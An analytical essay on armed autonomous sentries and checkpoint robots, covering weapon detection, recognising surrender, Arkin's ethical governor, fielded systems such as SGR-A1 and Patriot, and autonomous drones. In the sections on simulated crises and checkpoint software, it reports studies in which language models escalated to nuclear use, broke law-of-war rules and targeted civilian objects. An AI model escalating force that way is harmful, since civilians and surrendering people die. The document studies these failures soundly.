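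Equipment and clothing give the machine more evidence, but their meaning depends on the place and the season. Someone wearing a heavy coat in August might be hiding a bomb or might have a fever. Clothing is also the easiest cue to fake. An attacker can steal a uniform or a delivery driver's jacket, and a machine that learned from past attacks would be most easily fooled by someone who had studied those attacks.

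### Telling a tool from a weapon

Software is now good at finding weapons in clear pictures. Dumitru and Spînu's weapon detector scored 0.947 out of 1 on mean average precision, a measure that falls when a detector misses weapons or reports ones that aren't there. Hardly anybody at a real gate carries a weapon, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the detector's reports there than in the test. Most of the drivers soldiers suspect at a checkpoint are harmless for the same reason.

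Weapons are often harder to detect in video than in test images. *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* (2025) lists the usual causes, including poor picture quality, changing light, look-alike objects and the small size of a gun in the frame. Mustafa and Husain built a system that matches a photograph of a knife to a catalogue of 543 types, with about 125,000 other images mixed in as distractions. It scored 86 out of 100 on moderately difficult photographs and 63 on hard ones, which had odd angles, clutter, extreme light or a partly hidden knife. Identifying the exact type of knife takes more detail than noticing that somebody has one, so the drop suggests that detection could also suffer in such conditions but does not directly estimate by how much.

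Two methods can reduce false alarms. One is to raise an alarm only when several frames give the same result. Dumitru and Spînu used this, along with other filters, on their fire detector and cut its false alarms from 52% to 4%. It works well against brief errors but does little when an object looks like a gun in every frame. The other method is to look at the person's whole body. In *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025), a detector mistook a student's book for a gun until the researchers added information about how the student was standing and holding it.

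Blunt objects are a bigger problem. Several earlier systems could recognise only guns or knives, and *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* (2026) points out that foreign training data left out the blunt weapons common in India. More data would fix that omission, but no amount of data will let a machine tell from a pipe wrench's shape whether it is a weapon, because it is a tool until somebody swings it at a person. The machine has to judge how the object is being used, which again requires reading intent.

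Other sensors can help in the dark. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) suggested that in certain settings a machine might identify an enemy soldier by finding a body-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. In a farming district, this method would identify every farmer with a shotgun as an enemy, and a real enemy could presumably fool it with the right piece of metal.

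### Stepping back down

False alarms do less harm if the response stops once somebody finds the mistake. In October 2025, an AI gun-detection system at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a 16-year-old's empty crisp packet as a possible gun. School safety staff quickly worked out that there was no weapon, but armed police still came (Tsui and Sottile, *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*, CNN). The student, Taki Allen, told The Baltimore Banner that officers pointed their guns at him, and that he put his hands up and obeyed. They handcuffed and searched him. Spokespeople for the company behind the system and the school district said that the technology had worked as intended.

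The state's inspector general for education later rejected the claim that the system had mistaken the packet for a gun because Allen is Black, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. The Baltimore Banner reported that the district retrained its administrators and the police who work with them. Retraining them was probably the right response, because people had caught the detector's ordinary mistake but that had not stopped the officers.

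An armed robot would need a rule for dropping to a lower level of force as well as rules for moving up. Standing down whenever the camera no longer detects a weapon would be unsafe. If a knife disappears from view, the man holding it may have dropped it or put his hand behind his back, or the detector may have missed it. To have evidence that the threat has ended, the robot would need to detect both the knife on the ground and the man's empty hands.

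Delay also matters when a fight ends. In Dumitru and Spînu's system, the screen shows the last action label until the next one arrives, so "fight" can stay up for about two seconds afterwards. An operator at a monitor would hardly notice, but a machine authorised to use force whenever the label was "fight" would keep using it against somebody who had stopped.

A designer could make the robot slow to escalate and quick to stop, for example by requiring ten video frames that show a threat before it uses force but only one frame of empty hands before it stops. This protects people who surrender, but it also lets an attacker delay the robot by briefly opening his hands. The designer has to decide whether it is worse to use force on someone who is surrendering or to stop for someone who is still attacking.

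### Recognising surrender

A machine that fails to recognise a surrender may kill someone the law protects. Sparrow gives two reasons why surrender would be hard for machines to recognise. They must detect what people are doing, such as dropping a rifle, leaving cover or raising their hands. They must then interpret those actions, which is difficult because the accepted signals differ between countries and between types of unit.

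To recognise surrender, a machine would have to interpret several intentions at once. A surrendering soldier intends to stop fighting and submit to the enemy, intends the enemy to see this, and intends to make it so plain that missing it would be unreasonable. Some soldiers fake surrender in order to attack when the enemy relaxes, which is a war crime called perfidy. An enemy could easily exploit a machine that accepted every surrender, but a machine that treated all raised hands as a trick would be much worse, because it could attack people who were really surrendering.

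Sparrow sets out three possible standards for how well a machine must recognise surrender, without choosing between them. The first is to match soldiers as they actually behave, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin has defended as the right general standard for robots in war. The second is to match soldiers who make every reasonable effort. The third is to come close to perfection, on the grounds that soldiers who have surrendered have a right not to be attacked at all, and that a machine's ability to recognise things has no obvious upper limit. Suppose that soldiers in practice miss 10% of surrenders and careful soldiers miss 3% (invented figures). Replacing the average soldier with a machine that missed 5% would then save lives, but the machine would still fall short of what armies already demand of soldiers.

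He considers several ways round the problem:

- **Human permission.** A person approves each attack. This works only where there is a radio link and enough time, and a weapon used this way is no longer autonomous.
- **Limited targets.** The machine attacks only other machines, or only units that are firing. Enemy troops would soon learn to stop shooting when it came near.
- **Surrender beacons.** Troops carry a transmitter that signals surrender. Militias would not have them, and a soldier with a broken one could not surrender at all.
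- **Limited settings.** The army uses the machine only where the signals are clear. A tank crew that gives up usually turns the turret backwards, opens the hatches and climbs out, and a submarine surfaces and flies a white flag.

Sparrow thinks limiting the setting is the most promising option. He also distinguishes weapons on a "tight leash" from those on a "long leash". A torpedo can run for up to 40 minutes after a sailor fires it at a warship. If the ship surrenders during that time, the result is a tragedy but not a crime, because the sailor checked the target before firing. A machine that hunts for weeks is different, since no human has checked the target it picks. By that reasoning, a sentry robot armed at a gate for a month is on a long leash and would have to recognise surrender by itself.

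Part of Sparrow's argument is out of date. In 2015 he wrote that moving machines could not yet recognise objects robustly and in real time across varied surroundings. Cheap hardware can now detect weapons in live video, and software can locate a person's arms, so it should be able to recognise raised hands in a clear view. *Bombs Bots and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) responds to the objection that autonomous weapons cannot recognise such subtle cues, and argues that modern systems, despite their real limits, are a step towards less brutal warfare.

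Intentions remain difficult to recognise, and few people seem to be measuring that difficulty. For example, none of the 16 event types in Mustafa and Husain's test is a surrender. A badly wounded soldier, whom the law also protects, may be unable to signal anything.

Sparrow also doubted that a machine could take prisoners. If it can't, troops could surrender to it, wait for it to leave and, after a reasonable time, lawfully rejoin the fight. In July 2025, however, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots, and that drones had then guided them to Ukrainian lines. This only partly answers Sparrow's doubt, because human operators controlled the machines and recognised the surrender.

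### Language models in simulated crises

Once a machine has judged what a person is doing, it has to choose a response. Several researchers have tested how readily language models escalate, although their tests involved crises between countries. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models each play eight rival nations. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) set three newer models against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games.

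These results are weak evidence of how a robot guarding a gate would behave. The models played heads of state in writing, with time to deliberate and no real person in front of them, and a game about nuclear rivalry may well prompt nuclear moves. A gate robot would work from a few seconds of video, with a rule that already pairs most kinds of behaviour with a response.

*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested a task closer to a guard's work. It had eleven language models rate how urgently the police should respond to reports of incidents such as a street fight and a bicycle theft, then changed the description of the suspect. Calling him a Black man made little or no difference in three of the five scenarios. In the most racially loaded one, most of the models rated the call as *less* urgent, the reverse of what many people would expect. A tester who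 looked only for higher urgency ratings might have missed that the models were responding to a detail that should not have mattered.

The wording of the instructions probably matters at least as much as the choice of model. Changing the prompt moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from chance to near-expert level at rating faces, and could have a similar effect on decisions about force. An army would have to test the exact instructions it meant to use, and retest them after every edit.

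### Would people obey a robot?

Almost everything known about how people behave at gates and checkpoints comes from encounters with other people. Mustafa and Husain's recordings, for example, all show members of the public dealing with police officers. If people treat a robot differently, a machine trained on such footage will misclassify their behaviour.

They may well treat it differently. Heesen, Szenteczki and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of social context on human facial and gestural emotion expressions*, filmed 80 people in Britain as they watched funny, frightening and neutral film scenes. Those with a companion gestured more and moved their lower faces more than those who watched alone. No robots took part, so the study shows only that expressions depend on human company, and whether a robot would have the same effect is an open question.

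Experiments on obedience to robots have produced conflicting results. Cormier and colleagues (2013), in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, gave 27 people a tedious job renaming computer files and had either a man or a small humanoid robot urge them on whenever they tried to stop. Of those with the man, 86% continued to the end, compared with 46% of those with the robot. Robinette and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, had a robot guide each of 26 people to a meeting room, then set off a smoke alarm while they were inside. All 26 followed the robot out, even though half had seen it lose its way earlier. People may defer to a robot when they are frightened and assume it knows something, but ignore it when it is only pressing them to continue a dull task. Neither experiment used an armed robot or had a robot order anyone to stop.

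A robot's warnings would be less informative if harmless drivers often ignored them. In the invented checkpoint example, an ignored warning multiplied the odds of an attack by 18, because only 5% of harmless drivers ignored it. If half of them ignored a robot because they took it for a broken traffic sign, the factor would drop to 1.8. A car driving on would then be weak evidence of an attack, even if the robot's cameras were perfect.

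The effect could also change over time. Drivers who pass the robot every morning would learn what it does, and some would start to test it. An army could measure all this fairly cheaply by putting an unarmed robot at a real gate for a few months, with guards behind it, and recording who stops.

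## What has been built to warn, hold fire or shoot by rule?

Engineers have written detailed rules on the use of force into software, and armies have fielded guns that find their own targets, but few systems do both. The software with the most careful rules has run only in simulation. The weapons that fire real ammunition either follow a few short rules, which work tolerably well against missiles, or leave the decision to a soldier at a screen.

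### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known attempt is the ethical governor, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology presented in 2009, with funding from the US Army. Arkin took the name from the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. The governor is a program that sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. It works in five steps:

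1. The program turns sensor data, maps and intelligence into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". Each identification carries a level of certainty, which must reach a threshold that people set before the mission.
2. It checks every prohibition. Those from the law of war stay in permanent memory, and those from the rules of engagement (ROE) change with the mission. If any prohibition applies, the program blocks the attack.
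3. It checks the obligations, which come from the mission's ROE. An example is "enemy convoys must be engaged". If no obligation applies, the program blocks the attack.
4. It searches for a weapon and a firing position that would destroy the target with an acceptable level of harm to civilians and buildings.
5. If it finds one, the robot may fire. Otherwise the robot holds fire, and the program reports the reason.

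In logical notation, the robot may fire only if

D ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ F₂ ∨ …) ∧ (O₁ ∨ O₂ ∨ …) ∧ P

is true. D means that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty, each F is a prohibition that applies, each O is an obligation that applies, and P means that the expected harm is acceptable.

The obligations are unusual, because soldiers at war may generally attack any lawful target. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) argued that a robot needs more than permission to attack. Someone must have ordered the attack, which makes it easier to say who is responsible for it.

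In one of Arkin's published scenarios, a simulated drone with Hellfire missiles and 500-pound bombs finds an enemy convoy. A hospital lies to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. Attacking the convoy breaks no prohibition, and the rules of engagement require the drone to engage convoys. Targets in this area rate 2 on a 1-to-5 scale of military importance, and at that level the program permits only low collateral damage.

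The program tries the bomb first because the invented weapon data give the bomb a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy, against 20% for a Hellfire. It rejects every release position from which the blast would damage the hospital or the apartment building. It then finds a position that spares both buildings and approves the attack, although the people in the taxi may die.

The search starts with the most effective weapon, finds the least harmful position for it, and stops if the result is acceptable, so it does not find the least harmful attack overall. It never compares the bomb, which in the same data endangers civilians within 2,000 feet, with the Hellfire, which endangers them within 20 feet. A Hellfire might have spared the taxi but would probably have left the convoy intact. Some commanders would accept that tradeoff for such a minor target, but the programmer had already decided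 against it by choosing the order of the search.

In another scenario, the drone finds enemy fighters at a funeral, and the governor blocks the attack because a cemetery is cultural property. This re-enacts a 2006 decision by the US military not to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral.

### Overriding the governor

Arkin and his colleagues let people overrule the governor, but made it much harder to force an attack than to stop one. A single operator can stop an attack at once from the console. To force an attack that the governor has blocked, the operator must first read and tick off every rule the attack would break, and two authorised people must each send a separate code. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and his colleagues suggest that it may be wise to leave out the option to force an attack.

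The published logic has a small flaw. It combines the governor's output with the operator's override through an "exclusive or", so an override reverses the governor's decision. Suppose an operator uses the override to stop a permitted attack, and a second later the enemy surrenders and the governor withdraws its permission. If the override is still on, it turns "hold fire" into "fire". The two-person rule should prevent the attack, but separate controls for stopping and permitting an attack would be safer.

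### The facts the governor receives

The main objection is that the governor treats the facts it receives as correct. In the cemetery scenario, the program started with a map showing the cemetery and the correct information that the people there were enemy fighters. If the sensors had misidentified armed wedding guests in an open field as enemy fighters, no prohibition would have applied and the governor could have approved an attack on them. The claim by Arkin's team that a system without the override to permit fire "can only err on the side of not firing" therefore holds only if the identification is correct.

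The certainty threshold helps less than it seems to, because enemies may be as rare as attackers are at a checkpoint, where most drivers who come under suspicion are harmless.

Arkin acknowledged that his research relied heavily on the assumption that targets could be identified accurately. He replied that soldiers also struggle to identify targets in the confusion of battle, and that he expected future robots to do better, partly because a robot that need not protect itself can hold its fire for longer. This prediction concerns sensors and does not defend the governor's logic. It has proved fairly accurate for recognising objects, but much less so for recognising intentions.

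The governor could prevent some disasters even with poor identification of people. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the military's no-strike list, but the crew had taken off in a hurry without it. A governor would probably have blocked the attack, but only if the list had been loaded into its memory before takeoff.

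Arkin did not know whether the Pentagon would ever use the design. He told the science writer Paul Hyman that researchers hand in such projects and get little or no feedback.

### Newer ways to encode rules

One weakness of Arkin's logic is that every exception complicates a formula. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) encodes laws for robots in defeasible deontic logic, which handles exceptions by ranking the rules. "Deontic" means that the logic covers what is permitted, obligatory or forbidden, and "defeasible" means that a stronger rule can defeat a weaker one. Rules for a gate might look like this (an invented example):

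- r₁: a person approaches ⇒ shooting is forbidden
- r₂: the person attacks with a deadly weapon ⇒ shooting is permitted
- r₃: the person surrenders ⇒ shooting is forbidden
- r₃ > r₂ > r₁

A lawyer could add a fourth rule for prisoners without rewriting the first three. Being able to add rules this way would have helped the programmer who kept adding exceptions after the shooting of Roger Fortson, the airman who answered his door with a gun at his side. But the system would still need something other than these rules to determine whether Fortson was attacking.

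*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes to turn ROE, targeting directives and the commander's intent into executable clauses that a legal officer reviews. A separate program would check these clauses before the system acted. Some kinds of engagement would have to pass a separate check for each of several officers, so that one hacked component could not authorise force. The proposal leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper, and one of its examples is a search-and-rescue drone in a fictional exercise. The commander would judge a type of engagement in advance, without seeing the particular people involved, though the paper describes this as applying the commander's judgement to each engagement "at the speed of the system".

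### Language models at a simulated checkpoint

*A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose task is closer to a guard's. Small language models are put in charge of simulated drones, ground vehicles and robots around a checkpoint with four gates, and are given 30 short rules. The rules forbid lethal force unless sensors confirm hostile intent, and require the system to identify people before escalating and to keep watching if intent is ambiguous. When an unknown vehicle appears, the system must observe it, identify it, warn it, and escalate only if the threat is confirmed.

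The rules also divide the steps between machines. Drones may only observe, ground vehicles may block the way, and only ground robots may give a spoken warning. This is a sensible safeguard because a drone that can only observe cannot escalate by mistake.

The researchers gave four models the same ten commands. One was a report that an unknown vehicle was approaching the west gate. Another was an order to send every machine to the east gate, which would have broken the rule that each gate must always have at least one. Gemma-2B, the smallest model, succeeded at all ten and averaged 4.17 seconds from command to completion. LLaMA-3.1-8B succeeded at eight, or seven under stricter scoring. Qwen-2.5-7B did worst and failed the test with a single unknown vehicle.

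Four seconds is slow for a checkpoint, because a car at 50 km/h covers more than 50 metres in that time. Ten commands are also too few to establish reliability, since a system that fails a quarter of the time would still pass all ten about 6% of the time. None of the commands required a machine to decide whether to fire.

The design has two more serious weaknesses. First, the model that writes each plan also checks it, under a different prompt, before the machines carry it out, so the check may miss the same errors. Its verdict as checker is also the main measure of success. Second, the system shows the model only the three of its 30 rules whose wording best matches the command. In the paper's example of an unknown vehicle, those three did not include the rule on lethal force. A designer could easily fix this by showing the model every critical rule every time.

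Other researchers have tested whether language models know the rules at all:

- *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 21 models on the law of war, ROE and US military ethics rules, and found large differences between them as well as systematic failures.
- *WARBENCH* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 92.0% for legal compliance and Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a portable device, 31.0%. Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of all violations, and attacks on protected sites for 27%.
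- In the simulations in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), every model tested targeted civilian objects.

*WARBENCH* also found that how readily a model refused military questions did not predict whether its answers were lawful, so a cautious model may still give unlawful advice. The gap between large and small models matters because a weapon that has lost its radio link can use only the model it carries, which is probably small.

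DARPA, the US military's research agency, is working on tests to measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how well an autonomous system performs in it. The programme is called *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values* (ASIMOV).

### South Korea's border sentry

The SGR-A1 is a stationary armed robot that Samsung Techwin developed in the 2000s for the border with North Korea. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) describes three low-light cameras, heat and motion detectors, and software that spots people up to two miles away by day and one mile by night. The robot has a machine gun with a range of 800 metres. It can speak a warning, and it can recognise a surrender if the intruder drops their weapon and raises both hands.

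According to Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot*, the robot treats anyone who enters the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas as an enemy, then tries to identify the person by voice and an access code. It doesn't try to tell soldiers from civilians. Sales literature quoted in IFSEC Global's *Samsung Techwin’s latest* offers rubber bullets as well as live ones, and a sound device powerful enough to leave intruders nauseous on the ground.

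Whether the SGR-A1 could fire without a human command is disputed. In 2007 the head of the Samsung team said that a human *should* make the final decision to shoot, which Velez-Green takes to imply that the robot could make it. A report by California Polytechnic State University for the US Navy's research office also described an automatic mode. But Samsung told *Popular Science* that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button, and in 2010 a spokesman said that the robots could not fire automatically. Velez-Green points out that neither Samsung nor South Korea could easily have admitted to an automatic mode, given the bad publicity.

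Accounts also differ on where the robot was used. Velez-Green cites reports that South Korea tested it in the demilitarised zone in 2010 and then had several in operation there. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, found that South Korea had tried out the robot in Afghanistan and Iraq and had already retired it, but had never fielded it in the zone because the 1953 armistice bans weapons there. The ban does not settle the question, because both Koreas have kept armed guard posts in the zone anyway, but SIPRI's account is later and more detailed.

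SIPRI also reports that the SGR-A1 only alerted an operator, who took over, spoke to the intruder and decided whether to fire. An automatic mode is plausible, since a gun that can detect, track and aim at a person needs only a small software change to fire as well. But none of these accounts documents the robot shooting anyone, with or without an operator.

A later South Korean gun, DODAAM's Super aEgis II, can detect a person 3 kilometres away by day and 2.2 kilometres away at night. It can reportedly also sense explosives under a person's clothes. SIPRI found it guarding air bases and other sites in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

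### Israel's remote guns

Israel has far more experience of using such guns against people. Its Sentry Tech system puts 7.62 mm machine guns on towers along the Gaza fence, and observers in a command centre activate them, according to Aviation Week's *Israel Defends Gaza Border With Remote-Control Guns*. Michigan Public (2016) described one such room, where soldiers watched live video around the clock and controlled a camera and machine gun a couple of miles away. The system can automatically alert the soldiers to a person. An operator then takes over, can warn the person through the tower's audio equipment, and decides whether to fire.

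Middle East Eye's *Israel to deploy automated weapons in occupied West Bank, report says* cites an Israeli Army Radio report that Hamas used drones to disable the towers' guns early in its October 2023 attack, which let fighters cross the fence. Israel still planned to install dozens of the guns in the West Bank, at the entrances to settlements and other key points.

By June 2026, Israeli forces had also put machine guns and cameras on 23 cranes inside Gaza, according to Gaza's Government Media Office (The National, *Israeli surveillance cranes mounted with machineguns add to psychological pressure in Gaza*, 2026). On 13 June a bullet killed Khalil Al Masri at a coffee shop in Gaza City. Local investigators told his family that the shot had most likely come from a crane, because they had found no drone overhead and no gunfire nearby. The Israeli army had not commented. Unicef reported that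 a crane-mounted gun also shot a 12-year-old girl in the chest while she was in her tent (The New Arab, *Civilians in Gaza reportedly under fire from 'killer cranes' deployed by Israel*). Soldiers operate at least some of these guns remotely, and neither article reports that the guns choose their own targets.

In September 2022 Israel installed a different weapon at the Shuhada Street checkpoint in Hebron, in the West Bank. It fires tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets (The New Arab's *Israel installs remote-controlled weapons system at Hebron checkpoint, alarming Palestinians* (2022)). Two similar launchers overlook the al-Aroub refugee camp. According to the manufacturer, Smart Shooter, a person always selects the target and the ammunition (Associated Press' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank*). The software tracks the target and controls when the weapon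 can fire, allowing a shot only after it has calculated the wind, distance and speed.

The army said it was still testing the system, which lets soldiers aim at less sensitive parts of the body and avoid bystanders. Residents of al-Aroub said the launchers fired without warning and had repeatedly drenched the camp in gas. Both accounts could be accurate. A launcher that makes each shot more precise may still lead to more shots, because soldiers can fire it at the touch of a button from the safety of a tower.

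### Machines that shoot at missiles

Automatic air defences are much more common than sentry guns. SIPRI counted at least 89 countries with such systems in 2017, and only three models of robotic sentry gun in the world. One reason is that an air-defence computer can use much simpler rules. The ship-defence gun Phalanx checks three things on its radar:

- Is the object getting closer?
- Will it hit the ship if it continues on its present path?
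- Is its speed within a set range?

If the answers are all yes, Phalanx can fire by itself while a sailor supervises and can stop it. It gives no warning because a warning would not stop a missile.

A system that follows its rules can still select the wrong object. During the 1991 Gulf War, the battleship *Missouri* released a cloud of metal strips to confuse an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby American frigate, the *Jarrett*, locked onto the strips and fired. Four rounds hit the *Missouri* but injured nobody.

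Some weapons also hold fire by rule. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where a rocket will land and holds fire if that place is not worth defending. Britain's Dual-Mode Brimstone, a missile for attacking vehicles, can search an area for tanks and reject buses, cars and buildings by their radar image. The operator must judge beforehand whether the area contains civilians or friendly troops.

Tank defences leave people the least time. SIPRI found 17 models of "active protection system". These detect incoming rockets and shoot them down beside the tank. A system that takes 0.3 seconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the missile comes from at least 400 metres away, so the best ones react in under a thousandth of a second. The crew can switch the system off but cannot approve each shot.

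### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. On 23 March a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They sent an electronic query to check whether the aircraft was friendly, received no reply, and fired.

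A British inquiry found several causes. The software's description of an anti-radiation missile was broad enough to cover models from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The crew had trained to recognise general threats and had not learned enough about false alarms. They also lacked the communications equipment that would have given them a fuller picture. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed, but a missing reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile. As SIPRI notes, such identification systems can positively identify only friends, so an enemy and a friend with a broken transponder look the same. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

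On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy Hornet, which the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers made ready but gave no order to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

In the first case, people accepted a machine's wrong answer, a tendency researchers call automation bias. In the second, people had not understood what their own order would do. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later criticised how automatically crews operated the Patriot and how far their training had taught them to trust it. It also noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties within reach of some 60 Patriot units, while the batteries had engaged only nine Iraqi missiles. Like soldiers at a checkpoint, the Patriot crews mostly encountered traffic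 that posed no threat.

### Drones that finish an attack alone

Loitering weapons circle over an area and dive onto a target when they find one. In 2017 most of them flew under remote control, but SIPRI identified four in service that could find, track and attack targets on their own, including the Israeli Harpy and Harop.

The war in Ukraine has made a more limited kind of autonomy common. Jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot in the last few hundred metres, so manufacturers have added software that keeps the drone on course. The pilot marks a tank on the screen, and the drone follows it even if the video feed cuts out. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported in 2025 that such guidance had raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Its use is well established. However, the Pentagon's definition puts such a drone in the same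 category as a fire-and-forget missile.

Evidence of drones that choose their own targets is weaker.

| Place and date | Claim | Source of the claim | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2020 | Turkish Kargu-2 drones, programmed to attack without a data link, were among the weapons used to hunt retreating troops | A United Nations panel of experts | Whether the drones really attacked in that mode, and whether they killed anyone |
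| Ukraine, 2023 | Saker Scout drones found and attacked targets alone, on a small scale | The manufacturer | Which strikes these were |
| Ukraine, 2025 | Russian V2U drones search for and select targets with AI | Ukrainian military intelligence | How often Russia uses this function |
| Russia, June 2025 | Drones that lost their signal during a raid on bomber bases finished their attacks with AI | Ukraine's security service | Which hits the software was responsible for |

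The Libyan case is the most famous. *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (Kayser, 2022), a paper for the campaign Stop Killer Robots, includes the Kargu among ten examples. The manufacturer's chief executive has said that the drone can't select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button. In the Russian raid, satellite pictures confirmed that the drones had destroyed aircraft, but not who or what was steering the drones. People had also chosen the aircraft as targets beforehand, so even if the claim is true, the raid is closer to the case of the tank on the pilot's screen than to a drone choosing an unknown person to attack.

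Blanchard, in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, calls autonomous weapons a battlefield reality in Ukraine. He is probably right, because both sides use many drones and benefit from ones that resist jamming. But it is very hard to confirm that a particular strike was autonomous. A video of a drone hitting a truck looks much the same whether a pilot or a program is in control. Wreckage can reveal a powerful chip but not necessarily whether anyone had switched on the automatic mode. The best evidence would be the drone's log, which the explosion usually destroys.

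### Which systems have a graded response?

Several of these systems can give a warning, but only the checkpoint software and the SGR-A1 also have an option for less-than-lethal force.

| System | Warning | Force short of lethal | Who or what chooses the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkin's governor (simulated) | None | None | Software, with an operator override |
| Checkpoint software by Solanki and colleagues (simulated) | Speech from ground robots | Blocking the way | Software |
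| SGR-A1 | Speech | Painful sound and rubber bullets, according to sales literature | Operator, according to Samsung |
| Super aEgis II | Speech | None documented | Operator or software, depending on the mode |
| Sentry Tech | Operator's voice | None documented | Operator |
| Hebron and al-Aroub launchers | None, according to al-Aroub residents | Tear gas, stun grenades, sponge-tipped bullets | Soldier |
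| Phalanx | None | None | Software, with a sailor supervising |
| Patriot | Electronic query to the aircraft | None | Crew or software, depending on the mode |
| Drones with final guidance | None | None | Pilot chooses the target, software completes the attack |

Arkin's governor lacks a graded response because he wrote it for attacks on enemy forces in war, where the law doesn't require one. To adapt it for guarding a gate, a programmer would have to add a condition that the system may fire only if no lesser measure would work. Checking that condition requires predicting how a person will behave, which is much harder than computing the distance to a hospital.

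The Hebron launcher has several kinds of ammunition, but the Marine Corps guard would try talking before using even its lowest level of force. The SGR-A1 has the widest stated range, from speech to live fire, but the evidence that it could work through these steps without an operator is disputed.

Of the weapons actually built, Super aEgis II came closest to warning and then shooting by itself. DODAAM originally designed it to question a person, give a warning and then fire without an operator. Prospective customers worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added a mode in which a person must enter a password before the gun can shoot. The fully automatic mode remained available, but according to DODAAM, every customer had chosen the password mode by 2017.

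## May a machine use lethal force when no soldier is in danger?

Deadly force is the highest level of the Marine Corps continuum, and it is justified mainly by danger to a person. A guard may shoot a man who charges with a knife because the man could kill the guard. A sentry gun that warns people and then fires by itself has no life of its own to defend, so if the same man charges it when nobody else is near, the worst he can do is break it.

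### Fear and reasonable belief

In its training guide, the U.S. Marine Corps accepts genuine fear of death or serious injury as grounds for deadly force in an unarmed fight, but its rules on self-defence require a reasonable belief. A frightened recruit who mistakes a drunk's bear hug for an attempt to strangle him could meet the first standard but not the second. An investigator would probably expect the fear to be reasonable too, since the guide also requires a reasonable belief where it explains the highest level of force.

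Only the standard of reasonable belief makes sense for a machine. A gun turret doesn't fear death, and a programmer who gave it a "fear" score would be setting a threshold for shooting. Belief has a rough equivalent in software, which is an estimate of how likely someone is to kill. Inspectors could check that estimate against the evidence and against the threshold people had set for allowing a shot. A soldier who fires the same gun by remote control is in much the same position as the machine, because an attacker at the gate can't hurt someone in another building.

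The Marine Corps authorises deadly force in eight circumstances, and replacing a guard with a robot narrows only one of them, self-defence. Self-defence covers threats to Department of Defense "persons", which includes any Marines nearby but not the robot. The other seven circumstances concern other people, crimes, prisoners or property, and none requires the shooter to be in danger. In practice, a robot could still be justified in using deadly force much less often than a human guard, because the guard is often the person nearest to an attacker at a gate.

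Obstructing the mission isn't among the eight circumstances that permit a guard to use deadly force. A man who wrestles a blanket over the robot's cameras might be committing a hostile act, because he is obstructing its mission by force, but a guard needs more than that to use deadly force. The robot could sound an alarm and perhaps use its pepper spray, since the Marine Corps allows less-lethal force to prevent the destruction of the department's property when alternatives have failed.

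### Why a robot can wait

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argues that an armed robot has an advantage over a soldier because it doesn't have to put its own survival first, or value it at all. A soldier who waits for better evidence before firing may die, but a robot can hold its fire when it is unclear whether the target is an enemy, and a commander can sacrifice it if necessary.

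Arkin supports his wider case for robots with a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the Army Surgeon General's office. About 10% of soldiers and Marines reported unnecessarily hitting or kicking civilians or damaging their property. Troops with high anger were about twice as likely to do so, and losing a member of the team was linked to more violations. The survey is only indirect evidence about holding fire, because those questions weren't about shots fired in fear. In the Dutch experiment with the plastic-bullet cannon, which is more relevant, police officers mistakenly shot more surrendering suspects when the cannon could shoot back.

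In the invented checkpoint example, about 76% of the drivers who remained after two ignored warnings were attackers, or roughly three attackers for every harmless driver. Suppose a robot stands alone, far from any people, and every attacker would destroy it. If the army lets it shoot at that point instead of waiting, it saves about three robots for each harmless driver it kills. At an equally invented price of $200,000 a robot, the army would kill one harmless person for every $600,000 or so of equipment it saved.

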